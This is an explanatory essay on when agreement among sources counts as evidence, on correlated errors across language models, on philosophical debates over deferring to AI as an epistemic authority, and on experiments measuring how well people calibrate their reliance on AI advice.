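In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. Suppose a group chooses between two possible answers by majority vote. Each member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then a larger group is more likely to be right (ignoring ties), and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

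For example, if three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With 11 such judges, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right about 35% of the time.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but they think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified assumptions. The assumption that members judge independently is especially doubtful. Jurors in a trial all see the same evidence, as Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If the police have planted a bloodstained glove, 1,200 jurors could be as wrong as 12.

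### When does a second opinion add evidence?

Goldman used likelihood ratios to show that agreement from a guru's blind followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose a physician diagnoses a fracture in 80% of patients who have one and 20% of patients who don't. Her diagnosis of a fracture has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. If a patient had a 50% chance of having a fracture before the diagnosis, the chance is now 80%.

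When a second physician agrees with her, we multiply the 4 by another ratio:

P(he agrees, given that she is right) / P(he agrees, given that she is wrong).

If he is a timid junior who agrees with her 90% of the time whether or not she is right, this ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and a fracture is still 80% likely. If he is as accurate as she is and examines the patient independently, his ratio is 4, the combined ratio is 16 and the probability of a fracture rises to 94%. If he reads her notes first, but agrees 90% of the time when she is right and only 60% of the time when she is wrong, his ratio is 1.5, the combined ratio is 6 and the probability is 86%. Goldman's argument therefore requires only partial independence.

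Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that opinions can add evidence even when they aren't independent. He thinks Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has a similar objection, which Barnett discusses in *Belief Dependence*. For example, a student might copy a classmate's answer in a logic exam after making sure that the classmate is good at logic. The copied answer is then some evidence that the original is right, because it suggests that the classmate is reliable. Goldman could accept this example, since a student who chooses carefully whom to copy is more likely to copy a right answer than a wrong one.

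Barnett still thinks the number of people who agree can mislead us. He imagines that Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people tell it from the strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method correctly. Dawn says one chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. Barnett argues that the two answers are about equally likely to be right, because once we know what one person using the strut method believes, we can predict what the others will say. A million people who got the same answer from one chatbot are in much the same position as the people using the strut method.

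### What are ten similar opinions worth?

Most opinions are neither independent nor copies. Statisticians can estimate how much they are worth together with a formula that goes back to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. Suppose *n* sources each estimate a quantity, their errors vary equally, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. If the variance of one source's error is *v*, the variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has variance *v*/*m*. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

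n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten opinions with a correlation *r* of 0.6 are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent opinions. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, here about 1.7. If the correlation were 0.2, ten opinions would be worth about 3.6.

The formula measures how much averaging reduces random variation. It doesn't account for a bias that every source shares, so if all ten estimate a building's cost 20% too low, their average will also be 20% too low. It also assumes that every pair is equally correlated, and it can't be used to calculate how often a majority vote will be right.

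### How often do language models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one dataset, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Pairs of models chose the same wrong answer in 42% of these cases on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

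Random choice is a low standard because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting, and humans might often choose the same ones. But shared errors make a vote less useful, whatever causes them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting often failed to select that answer.

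Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges, even though different companies built them. Ten judges based on five smaller models had an error correlation of only 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges, but they were right much less often.

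A panel of 11 judges that mixed leading models with smaller ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading models. A person choosing a panel therefore needs to know how accurate its members are as well as how independent.

Asking one model repeatedly adds even less than asking different models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 questions that called for rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers. Answers from different models had a correlation of about 0.59, so 30 of them would be worth about 1.65.

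The researchers also let copies of a model see each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the answers varied 93% less, but the error they shared had hardly changed. Someone who saw only the final answers might mistake their close agreement for strong confirmation.

### When agreement is still informative

Agreement is more useful when there are many ways to be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve the same problems separately. All four agreed on 85% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500, and their shared answer was right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time.

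Liu explains that when models make mistakes in mathematics, they rarely agree on the same wrong answer. In science, they more often share a misleading habit, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. Unanimity can be even less reliable on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight AI-generated answers to each of many medical questions. When all eight agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three standard sets of questions, and 79% of the time on a much harder set.

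Disagreement can also help users, because it means at least one answer is wrong. In Liu's study, a panel of four different models got 70% of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition right, while the most common of 32 answers from a single model was right 43% of the time. A user with a mathematics problem has good reason to try several models and look more closely if they disagree.

### Why do different models make the same mistakes?

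Developers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) attributes the models' similar mistakes to their shared training data, design (the transformer), and training objective (predicting the next piece of text). If a false claim appears on thousands of websites, models from several companies may all learn it.

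This is plausible, but researchers haven't established how much each cause contributes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. Their errors had a correlation of 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 between families, so most of the similarity remained across families. In a small experiment with three models, Hossain and colleagues found that one kind of later training, which rewards preferred answers, made errors slightly less similar.

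Some questions are harder than others. If every model does worse on questions about rare diseases, their errors will be correlated even if they have learned no false claims in common. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that shared difficulty explained most of the joint errors that copies of a model made in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and that mixing different models wouldn't remove it. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which they measured by smaller models' mistakes, the correlation between leading models' errors hardly changed on their main dataset. Faulty answer keys can also make models seem to share errors, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found suspicious answers for only 5.5% of their questions, and removing these made little difference.

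Since the causes are uncertain, a hospital or law firm can't assume that buying systems from two companies will give it two independent opinions. It can test both on the same cases and count how often they make the same mistake.

### Are human experts more independent?

Human experts also learn from the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. In 1980, five specialists would probably have given an ulcer patient the same mistaken theory about stomach acid. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should assume experts are independent unless we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third expert, even if they have never met.

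Some evidence suggests that AI models' errors are more alike than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters was usually 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The people and the models didn't answer the same questions, so the comparison is rough. Physicians who trained at the same hospital may also be much more alike than members of a forecasting crowd.

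The number of people who depend on one source matters too. A physician with a mistaken belief mostly harms her own patients, but a fault in a popular AI system can affect patients in every hospital that uses it. Researchers call widespread dependence on the same or similar systems an algorithmic monoculture. Kim and colleagues simulated one in hiring, using real résumés. Each of 20 firms chose a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If each firm had picked its interviewees at random, only about 0.3% would have got none.

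Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and human recruiters would have rejected many of them too. But a good applicant whom one model rejects because of her unusual career may have little chance with the others. Applying to more firms helps her less than it would if the firms' mistakes were independent.

### How to get a more independent check

The hospital whose scan system misses 6% of lung tumours could buy a second system that also misses 6%. If the two systems' errors had a correlation of 0.6, about 3.7% of tumours would be missed by both. The hospital's radiologists miss 10%, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.2 with the first system's, only about 2% of tumours would be missed by both the radiologists and that system. The radiologists would then be a better check on the first system than the second system would be, despite being less accurate, provided they read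 the scans without seeing the first system's results.

A different method can be even more independent. A biopsy doesn't depend on how anyone reads the scan, and a second scan three months later can show whether a spot has grown. An engineer who doubts an AI system's estimate of a beam's strength can load a sample until it breaks. These measurements can also be wrong, but probably not because of a false claim that the AI system learned from the web.

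Someone can write the argument for a mathematical result as a formal proof, in a language precise enough for a program called a proof checker to verify every step. The program applies fixed rules of logic, so it won't accept a step just because it resembles arguments in textbooks. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because the program would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

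Many questions have no proof or simple measurement, but people can still look for evidence outside the model. In *Unanimously Wrong*, researchers gave models documents that argued against their unanimous answers. The models changed 14% to 26.5% of their wrong answers on the three standard sets of questions, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of their right ones. Telling them to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Outside evidence therefore helped more than asking the models to think again, although most of the wrong answers still did not change.

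A web page that supports an AI system's answer may not be independent evidence, because another AI system may have written it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 9% of newly published American news articles are at least partly AI-generated, and warns that AI systems increasingly draw on one another. A lawyer checking a chatbot's account of a judgment should therefore read the judgment itself, not a summary. Someone who has asked two chatbots whether two medicines are safe together can read the manufacturers' leaflets, or ask a pharmacist without first mentioning the chatbots' answers.

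## Should a user defer to the AI or weigh its answer against their own judgement?

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot's answer is yes, but she vaguely remembers reading a warning about one of them. If the chatbot is right about medicines more often than she is, should she ignore her memory or let it count against the answer?

Before chatbots existed, philosophers were already debating this question using physicians and priests as examples. They call a source an epistemic authority for someone if it is much better placed than that person to reach the truth in some domain. On the preemption view, an authority's verdict should replace the person's own reasons. On the total evidence view, the person should weigh the verdict as one strong reason among all the others.

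### The case for preemption

Linda Zagzebski is the best-known defender of preemption, the view that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons instead of adding to them (*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, 2014). She adapted the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who had used it to explain political authority. For example, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it, without first weighing whether she is in a hurry or might be fined.

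One of Zagzebski's tests for when to defer to an authority is whether a person using their mind as well as they can would judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by adopting the authority's belief than by working it out themselves. Since people make this judgement for themselves, she thinks deference is compatible with intellectual autonomy.

Raz's argument from track records is the main argument for preemption. Suppose someone makes up her own mind first and then gives some extra weight to the authority's view. Where the extra weight changes her mind, she will be wrong only as often as the authority. Where she still disagrees, she will be wrong as often as before, which is more often than the authority. She can match its record only by adopting its view every time. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes experiments that Zagzebski uses to support this argument. A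 light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the subject predicts the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. Humans choose green about 75% of the time and are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Arnon Keren, who also defends preemption, objects that a person who disagrees with an authority can suspend judgement, which is at least better than believing something false. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that the person will do best by following the authority both in believing and in suspending judgement.

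Constantin and Grundmann defend a more limited version in *Epistemic Authority*. They argue that an authority's belief normally gives a layperson reason to think that someone better qualified has already evaluated her evidence. That reason undermines her own evaluation, much as learning that a laboratory mixed up its samples undermines a diagnosis based on them.

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives the example of Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein rejected the everyday idea of simultaneity. Her experience suggests that two events either happen at the same time or don't. But Einstein had that kind of experience too, so if Sara weighs hers against his conclusion, she will either count the same evidence twice or weigh it less well than he did.

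Grundmann's argument doesn't apply if the layperson has reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgement rests on reasons from outside his field, or that the same evidence could reasonably support different answers. It also covers only reasons within the expert's domain. A patient in terrible pain can reject a physician's conclusion from a brain scan that she isn't in pain, because she has a better way of finding out.

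### When an authority seems obviously wrong

Lackey thinks preemption could require people to believe absurd things. Zagzebski had considered a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She thought the patient could stop treating the physician as an authority, because he would trust his belief that the dose was too high more than his judgement of the physician. Lackey answers that the patient would then just be weighing evidence.

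Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, since a reason that no longer counts can't overturn anything. He thinks the patient can still refuse, because the patient would have heard if physicians ever prescribed so many pills. But Grundmann admits that a patient in an isolated community who can't find out what other physicians prescribe might be rational to accept the instruction.

Grundmann's view is hard to believe, but he has a good reason for not letting people reject expert claims merely because they sound absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers to let the contestant switch. About 85% of people don't switch, because the two remaining doors seem equally likely to hide the car. But switching wins two times out of three, because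 the first choice is right only one time in three. A contestant who trusted her own impression over the mathematicians' answer would lose twice as often as one who switched.

Lackey also criticizes the track-record argument. She argues that even if people should always follow an authority, they could keep their own reasons and give its verdict enough weight to always outweigh them. She thinks they would do even better to follow the authority except when they know, or are certain, that it is wrong.

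Lackey recommends treating experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh alongside other evidence, much as Ward wants jurors to do. An authority could answer questions with "Because I said so", but a good adviser can explain her reasons. Lackey imagines an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of a competent colleague who reviewed his tests. Matilda knows the diagnosis is right, but Lackey thinks she is unfit to assert it as an expert because she can't answer the patient's questions about it.

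In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey raises a problem for the modified versions of preemption too. Some experts exploit the people who defer to them. Larry Nassar, a doctor for the US women's gymnastics team, sexually abused patients for years while telling them it was medical treatment. If a doctor's word about treatment cancels a patient's own reasons, it may cancel the reasons that could have protected her. Grundmann's limits would help a patient who knows that other doctors don't do such things, but a child may not know this. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower form of preemption, in which people may rationally disagree with authorities only in a limited range of cases.

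### Reasons worth keeping

Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that preemption has especially troubling results when the authority and the layperson agree. Suppose a student proves a theorem and her teacher confirms that it is true. If the teacher's word replaced the proof as her reason for believing the theorem, she would believe it only because her teacher said so, even though she had understood why it was true.

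On Zagzebski's view, the student still has her proof but no longer uses it to support her belief. Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues that people who have reasons for a belief but don't use them are less justified than they could be. Dormandy would let the student base her belief on both the proof and the teacher's word.

Grundmann replies that relying on the expert is safer even when the layperson agrees, because the layperson may be right by accident. The student's proof might have a gap that she can't see. This is a good reason for her to rely more on the teacher than on the proof, but not a reason to ignore the proof.

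Some preemptionists argue that trusting an authority means lowering one's guard, and therefore not using one's own reasons even as a backup. Jäger rejects this argument in *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism*. A backup can be useful because, as Lackey points out, people who ignore all other evidence while they defer will have little to fall back on if they later lose faith in the authority.

### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority?

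Zagzebski thought a satellite navigation system could be an authority for a driver, though she considered a person's authority stronger because it can involve trust between people. Rico Hauswald has since argued that some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities". On his account, an authority must be better placed to provide reliable knowledge but doesn't need beliefs of its own. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees that some systems could qualify.

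In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate they are. They base this on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge in terms of intellectual abilities. They also deny that high accuracy obliges people to rely on a system's predictions. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Mizrahi argues that large language models can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable.

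These objections may show that nobody has a duty to believe an AI system, but they don't refute the track-record argument, which requires only that the source be right more often than the user. If a system that reads scans finds more tumours than a family physician, the physician will miss fewer by following it, whether or not it has expertise.

Lange worries instead that the usual objections to preemption are even stronger for AI. Human experts may hesitate or contradict themselves, which people can take as a sign to be careful, but he thinks AI systems lack these signs. Their general success may also lead users to assume that a system has already considered everything the users know. A physician who adopts an opaque system's diagnosis gives up her own reasons and gets none from the system.

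This describes a tumour detector better than it describes a chatbot, which can offer reasons and answer questions as Lackey's adviser would. But the reasons it gives may not explain how it produced its answer, so users may get what looks like advice without being able to judge it the way they could judge a good adviser's.

### Lange's four conditions

Lange proposes a total evidence view of AI, on which a system's answer adds to the user's own reasons. Users should withhold or reconsider their deference if:

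- the question lies outside the domain for which the system has passed suitable tests
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user should defer. Lange adds that few current systems easily meet the requirements for being an authority. Some medical imaging systems come close, because they do a narrow task, have been through rigorous clinical tests and let physicians question odd results.

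A layperson would find some of these conditions hard to apply. A hospital can ask which patients and scanners the developers tested a tumour detector on. A chatbot answers questions about medicines, tax and poetry, but its users rarely know which of these subjects it has been properly tested on.

Repeated errors are also hard to recognise. A system that is right 90% of the time has about a 32% chance of making at least three mistakes in 20 answers, so a user who finds three can't tell whether the system is worse than its developers claim. To find them at all, she needs some other way to learn the right answers.

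Anyone can notice that two sources disagree, but knowing whether they are comparably reliable may take expertise. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) discusses a related tension between using evidence to identify authorities and then believing them because they are authorities.

Laypeople are best placed to notice evidence the system doesn't have. The woman with the two medicines may know that she has kidney disease, which the chatbot can't take into account unless she mentions it. Lange suggests giving the system the missing information and asking for a new assessment. The woman can do that easily, but only if she realises that her kidneys might matter.

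"Otherwise defer" sounds a lot like preemption. If none of the four conditions applies, the user accepts the system's answer even if her own reasons point the other way. Grundmann makes similar exceptions, for questions outside the expert's domain and for evidence the expert lacks. He and Lange would often give the user the same advice.

In *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism*, Hauswald argues that some compromises of this kind can't explain how a layperson could rationally go on disagreeing with an authority. Lange's rule has the same difficulty when a user checks all four conditions, finds that none applies and still disagrees. Lange could answer that the user's own reasons should at least affect how confident the user is.

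### When the AI is right 90% of the time

Suppose the chatbot is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions about medicines, and the woman is right about 70%. Half of the correct answers are yes, and her errors are independent of the chatbot's. For 100 questions, the average results would be:

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Woman right | 63 | 7 |
| Woman wrong | 27 | 3 |

The user and the chatbot disagree on 34 questions, and the chatbot is right on 27 of them (79%). They agree on the other 66 and are right on 63 of them (95%).

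Raz's argument correctly implies that she should choose the chatbot's answer. When they disagree, the chatbot is nearly four times as likely to be right as she is. She will be right 90 times if she always chooses its answer, but only 80 times if she keeps her own in a random half of the disagreements.

But if she ignored her own judgement, she would be 90% confident in every answer, when she should be 95% confident if they agree and 79% if they don't. This supports the total evidence view. In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz also conclude that preemption is false, based on a formal model and some assumptions about reliability.

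The difference matters when she decides whether to take the medicines. Suppose taking an unsafe pair would harm her six times as much as a safe pair would help her. By the threshold rule, she should take them only if the probability that they are safe is above 6/7, or about 86%. Taking them is reasonable if she and the chatbot both think they are safe. If she thinks they aren't, she should ask a pharmacist first. By asking about all 34 disagreements, she could catch seven of the chatbot's ten mistakes.

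Keren was therefore right that suspending judgement can make sense. Zagzebski's reply that an authority can suspend judgement too doesn't help here, because the chatbot answered without being told that the woman disagreed.

If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, the odds favour its answer by nine to one. A user whose own judgement is usually right 70% of the time has odds of only seven to three for hers, so she needs independent evidence stronger than nine to one to override the chatbot. If she finds a warning in a leaflet that supports her answer, and evidence of this kind is right 95% of the time, it favours her answer by 19 to one. Weighed against the chatbot's answer, this makes her about 68% likely to be right (19/28).

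Lackey's policy of following an authority unless one is certain it is wrong depends on how reliable that certainty is. Suppose the woman feels certain about 20 of the 100 questions and relies on the chatbot for the other 80. If she is right about 95% of the 20, she will get 91 answers right, one more than if she always deferred. If she is right about only 80%, she will get 88. Feeling certain is therefore a good reason to override the chatbot only if people who feel that way are right more than 90% of the time.

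These figures assume that her errors are independent of the chatbot's. If both learned the same false claim from the web, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Her opinion could also add nothing, if the chatbot's answer already reflects everything she knows about the question, as Einstein's reflected Sara's experience. With the same accuracies of 90% and 70%, they would then agree on 75 of the 100 questions, and the chatbot would be right 90% of the time whether or not she agreed. In that case, preemption would give her the right level of confidence.

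A hospital could find out which of these situations its physicians are in by having them record their own diagnoses before seeing the system's, then comparing both with what it later learned about the patients. If the system was wrong more often when the physicians disagreed with it, their disagreement would be a reason to do another test. If it was right just as often when they disagreed, they would have no reason to reject its answer unless they had information that it lacked. Making their own diagnoses first would also help them keep their skills, which Lange fears they could lose by always deferring.

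## How well do people match their reliance on AI to its reliability?

Researchers have found in many experiments that people often accept too much AI advice in some cases and too little in others. A hospital that compared its physicians' own diagnoses with its AI system's would learn when the physicians should overrule the system, and might also find that they overrule it at the wrong times.

### Two kinds of mistake

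Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept wrong advice, and under-reliance or aversion when they reject correct advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

Suppose two physicians ask an AI system the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and it gets 90 right. The first physician accepts the 90 right answers and rejects the ten wrong ones, so she is right every time. The second also accepts 90 answers, but the ten he rejects are all right, so he is right only 80 times, fewer than if he had accepted everything. If researchers asked them to rate their trust in the system from one to seven, both might truthfully answer six, because both follow it 90% of the time. To measure how often people accept wrong answers or reject right ones, researchers have to know which answers were right and which ones people accepted.

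Asking people how much they trust an AI system can fail to reveal changes in how often they catch its errors. In an experiment reported in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw a picture and description of a social situation, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers had planted errors in much of this reasoning and varied how confident it sounded. People's trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (0.82). Confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that someone would report an error by about 39%, compared with a neutral tone, but hardly changed how much people said they trusted the system.

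### Physicians and an AI agent

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, tried to measure both mistakes. Three American physicians reviewed 315 cases from medical exams and textbooks, and ranked three AI systems' answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. One system was OpenAI's o3 working as an agent that could search the medical literature, analyse images and use clinical calculators. The physicians could see these steps. The other two systems were GPT-4o, an older model, and o3 without the tools.

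The agent was right in only 34.9% of cases. The researchers counted over-reliance when a physician ranked a wrong answer first, which happened with 49 of the agent's wrong answers (23.9%). They counted aversion when a physician ranked a right answer second or third, which happened with five of its right answers (4.6%). For o3 without tools, physicians over-relied on 67 of the wrong answers (27.4%) and showed aversion to 37 of the right ones (52.9%).

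Three physicians and five rejected answers are too few to say much about the medical profession. The definitions of over-reliance and aversion are a bigger problem. Some answer has to come first in every ranking, so if all three answers were wrong, one of them counted as over-reliance even if the physician would never have used it on a patient. A right answer ranked second to another right answer counted as aversion. The rankings are better evidence of which answers the physicians found convincing than of reliance. The physicians ranked the agent's answer first 154 times, and 49 of those answers, almost a third, were wrong.

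### Advisers who use AI

Patients often rely on professionals who use AI, rather than consulting it themselves. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with an adviser. Some advisers overlooked an invalid course, then discovered the mistake by checking a rule book or learned of it from an AI assistant. Every student ended up with a valid schedule. Participants put less trust in the advisers who had made mistakes, but they didn't trust the assistant more for catching them.

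The same team then showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for blood clots. The technician's mistakes again lowered people's opinion of him and had no detectable effect on their opinion of the AI system (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026). Both reactions may be reasonable, because the mistakes were evidence about the technician, and the AI system was right whether or not there was a mistake to catch.

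People also seem to have given the technician credit for the competence of an AI system that monitored him, which is harder to defend. They rated his expertise at 5.7 out of 7 on average when the system monitored him automatically, and at 4.6 when he checked his scans against a reference book, although he performed equally well in both versions. Neither experiment could measure over-reliance, because the AI was never wrong and the participants only rated what they saw.

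People who distrust human advisers might prefer a chatbot. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), 55 Colombian students chose whom to consult in 30 situations: a chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend of their own age, an adult or a priest. They chose adults 35% of the time and chatbots 28%, but preferred chatbots for factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented. In the three situations the researchers analysed most closely, students who trusted people less were more likely to choose the chatbot.

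The evidence for the title's claim is weak. The researchers didn't change anyone's level of trust, so something else about the students could explain both their distrust and their choices. Their statistical models also predicted the choices poorly. Given one student who chose the chatbot and one who didn't, the models would correctly identify which was which only 54% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The students also received no advice, so the study can't show whether those who chose the chatbot relied on it too much.

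### The public and medical chatbots

In a 2026 poll that *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites, 32% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. The best evidence on how well this works is a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

The researchers gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a student's sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they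 normally would at home, usually a web search or their own knowledge.

When given the cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

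Part of the problem was that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations, much less often than when they had the full description. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Even when a model did mention a relevant condition, users left it out of their final answer about half the time. Only 34% of the models' suggestions were right, so aversion to AI advice doesn't fully explain these omissions. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39% were right, so users were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions.

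The model also caused some of the failures. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models in this trial are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a newer model's score on a medical exam wouldn't show that people get better advice from it, because exam scores in the trial were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict those results well either.

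A test without real users can also make a system look worse than it is. *CARE-Bench* reports a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of problems that people could treat at home. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blame these failures on the study's format, objecting that it made the system choose from four options and didn't let it ask questions. To settle this, researchers would have to watch real patients use the service and find out what happened to them.

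### Do people and AI do better together?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

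When people were better at the task than the AI system, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that combinations did worse at making decisions and better at creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall gain or loss, which left some hope that the problem was fading.

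Newer experiments don't support that hope. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all of which tested generative AI and almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, this time by 0.35.

People can get this result without being foolish. If the woman with the two medicines followed her chatbot, which is more accurate than she is, in a random half of their disagreements, she would be right more often than she would be alone, but less often than the chatbot. She would need to know that the chatbot was more reliable to match its accuracy, and be able to tell when it was wrong to do better.

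The new analysis has weaknesses. Only 171 of the results include how well the AI system did alone, and these experiments may be unusual. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. An agent based on a different family of models also checked samples of the work, but the researchers acknowledge that different models may make the same mistakes.

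### What makes wrong answers convincing

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI model's reasoning helps people decide when to overrule it. The 752 participants played hiring managers and earned money for correct answers. For each of 40 candidates, they made a decision, saw the model's recommendation and then decided again. For the first 20 candidates, they and the model had the same information about education and experience. For the other 20, the participants also learned how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, which mattered more than either education or experience. The researchers told them that the model didn't have this information.

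Participants who saw only the model's recommendation agreed with it on 77.3% of the last 20 candidates. Those who also saw its reasoning agreed on 81.3% if the reasoning was brief and 81.7% if it was long. The information about personality raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group that saw no reasoning, 16.2 points in the group that saw brief reasoning, and 15.0 points in the group that saw long reasoning. These differences are small, but they appeared when participants knew that the model lacked an important fact, which is one of Lange's conditions for not simply deferring.

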